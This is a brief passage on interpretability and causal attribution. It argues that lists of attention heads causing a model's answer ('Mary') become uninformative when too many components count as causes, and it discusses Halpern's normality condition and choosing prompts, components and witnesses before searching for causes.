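The reply is much weaker when allowing components to take any value makes the list long. If nearly every head is a cause of nearly every answer, the list for "Mary" will be almost the same as the list for an unrelated answer. Such a list shows which heads are connected to the output, but not why the model produced "Mary" on this prompt.

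A later selection step can't fix every wrong verdict either. If nobody used the poison, most people would say that the antidote wasn't a cause of the victim's survival at all, rather than a cause too unimportant to mention. We can't distinguish this case from the forest fire with two sufficient causes by the equations alone, so Halpern makes normality part of the definition of a cause.

In a large network, nobody could compute 10¹⁷ joint causes and then choose among them, so the researcher has to decide which prompts, components and witnesses matter before the search begins. Those decisions determine which causes the search can find.
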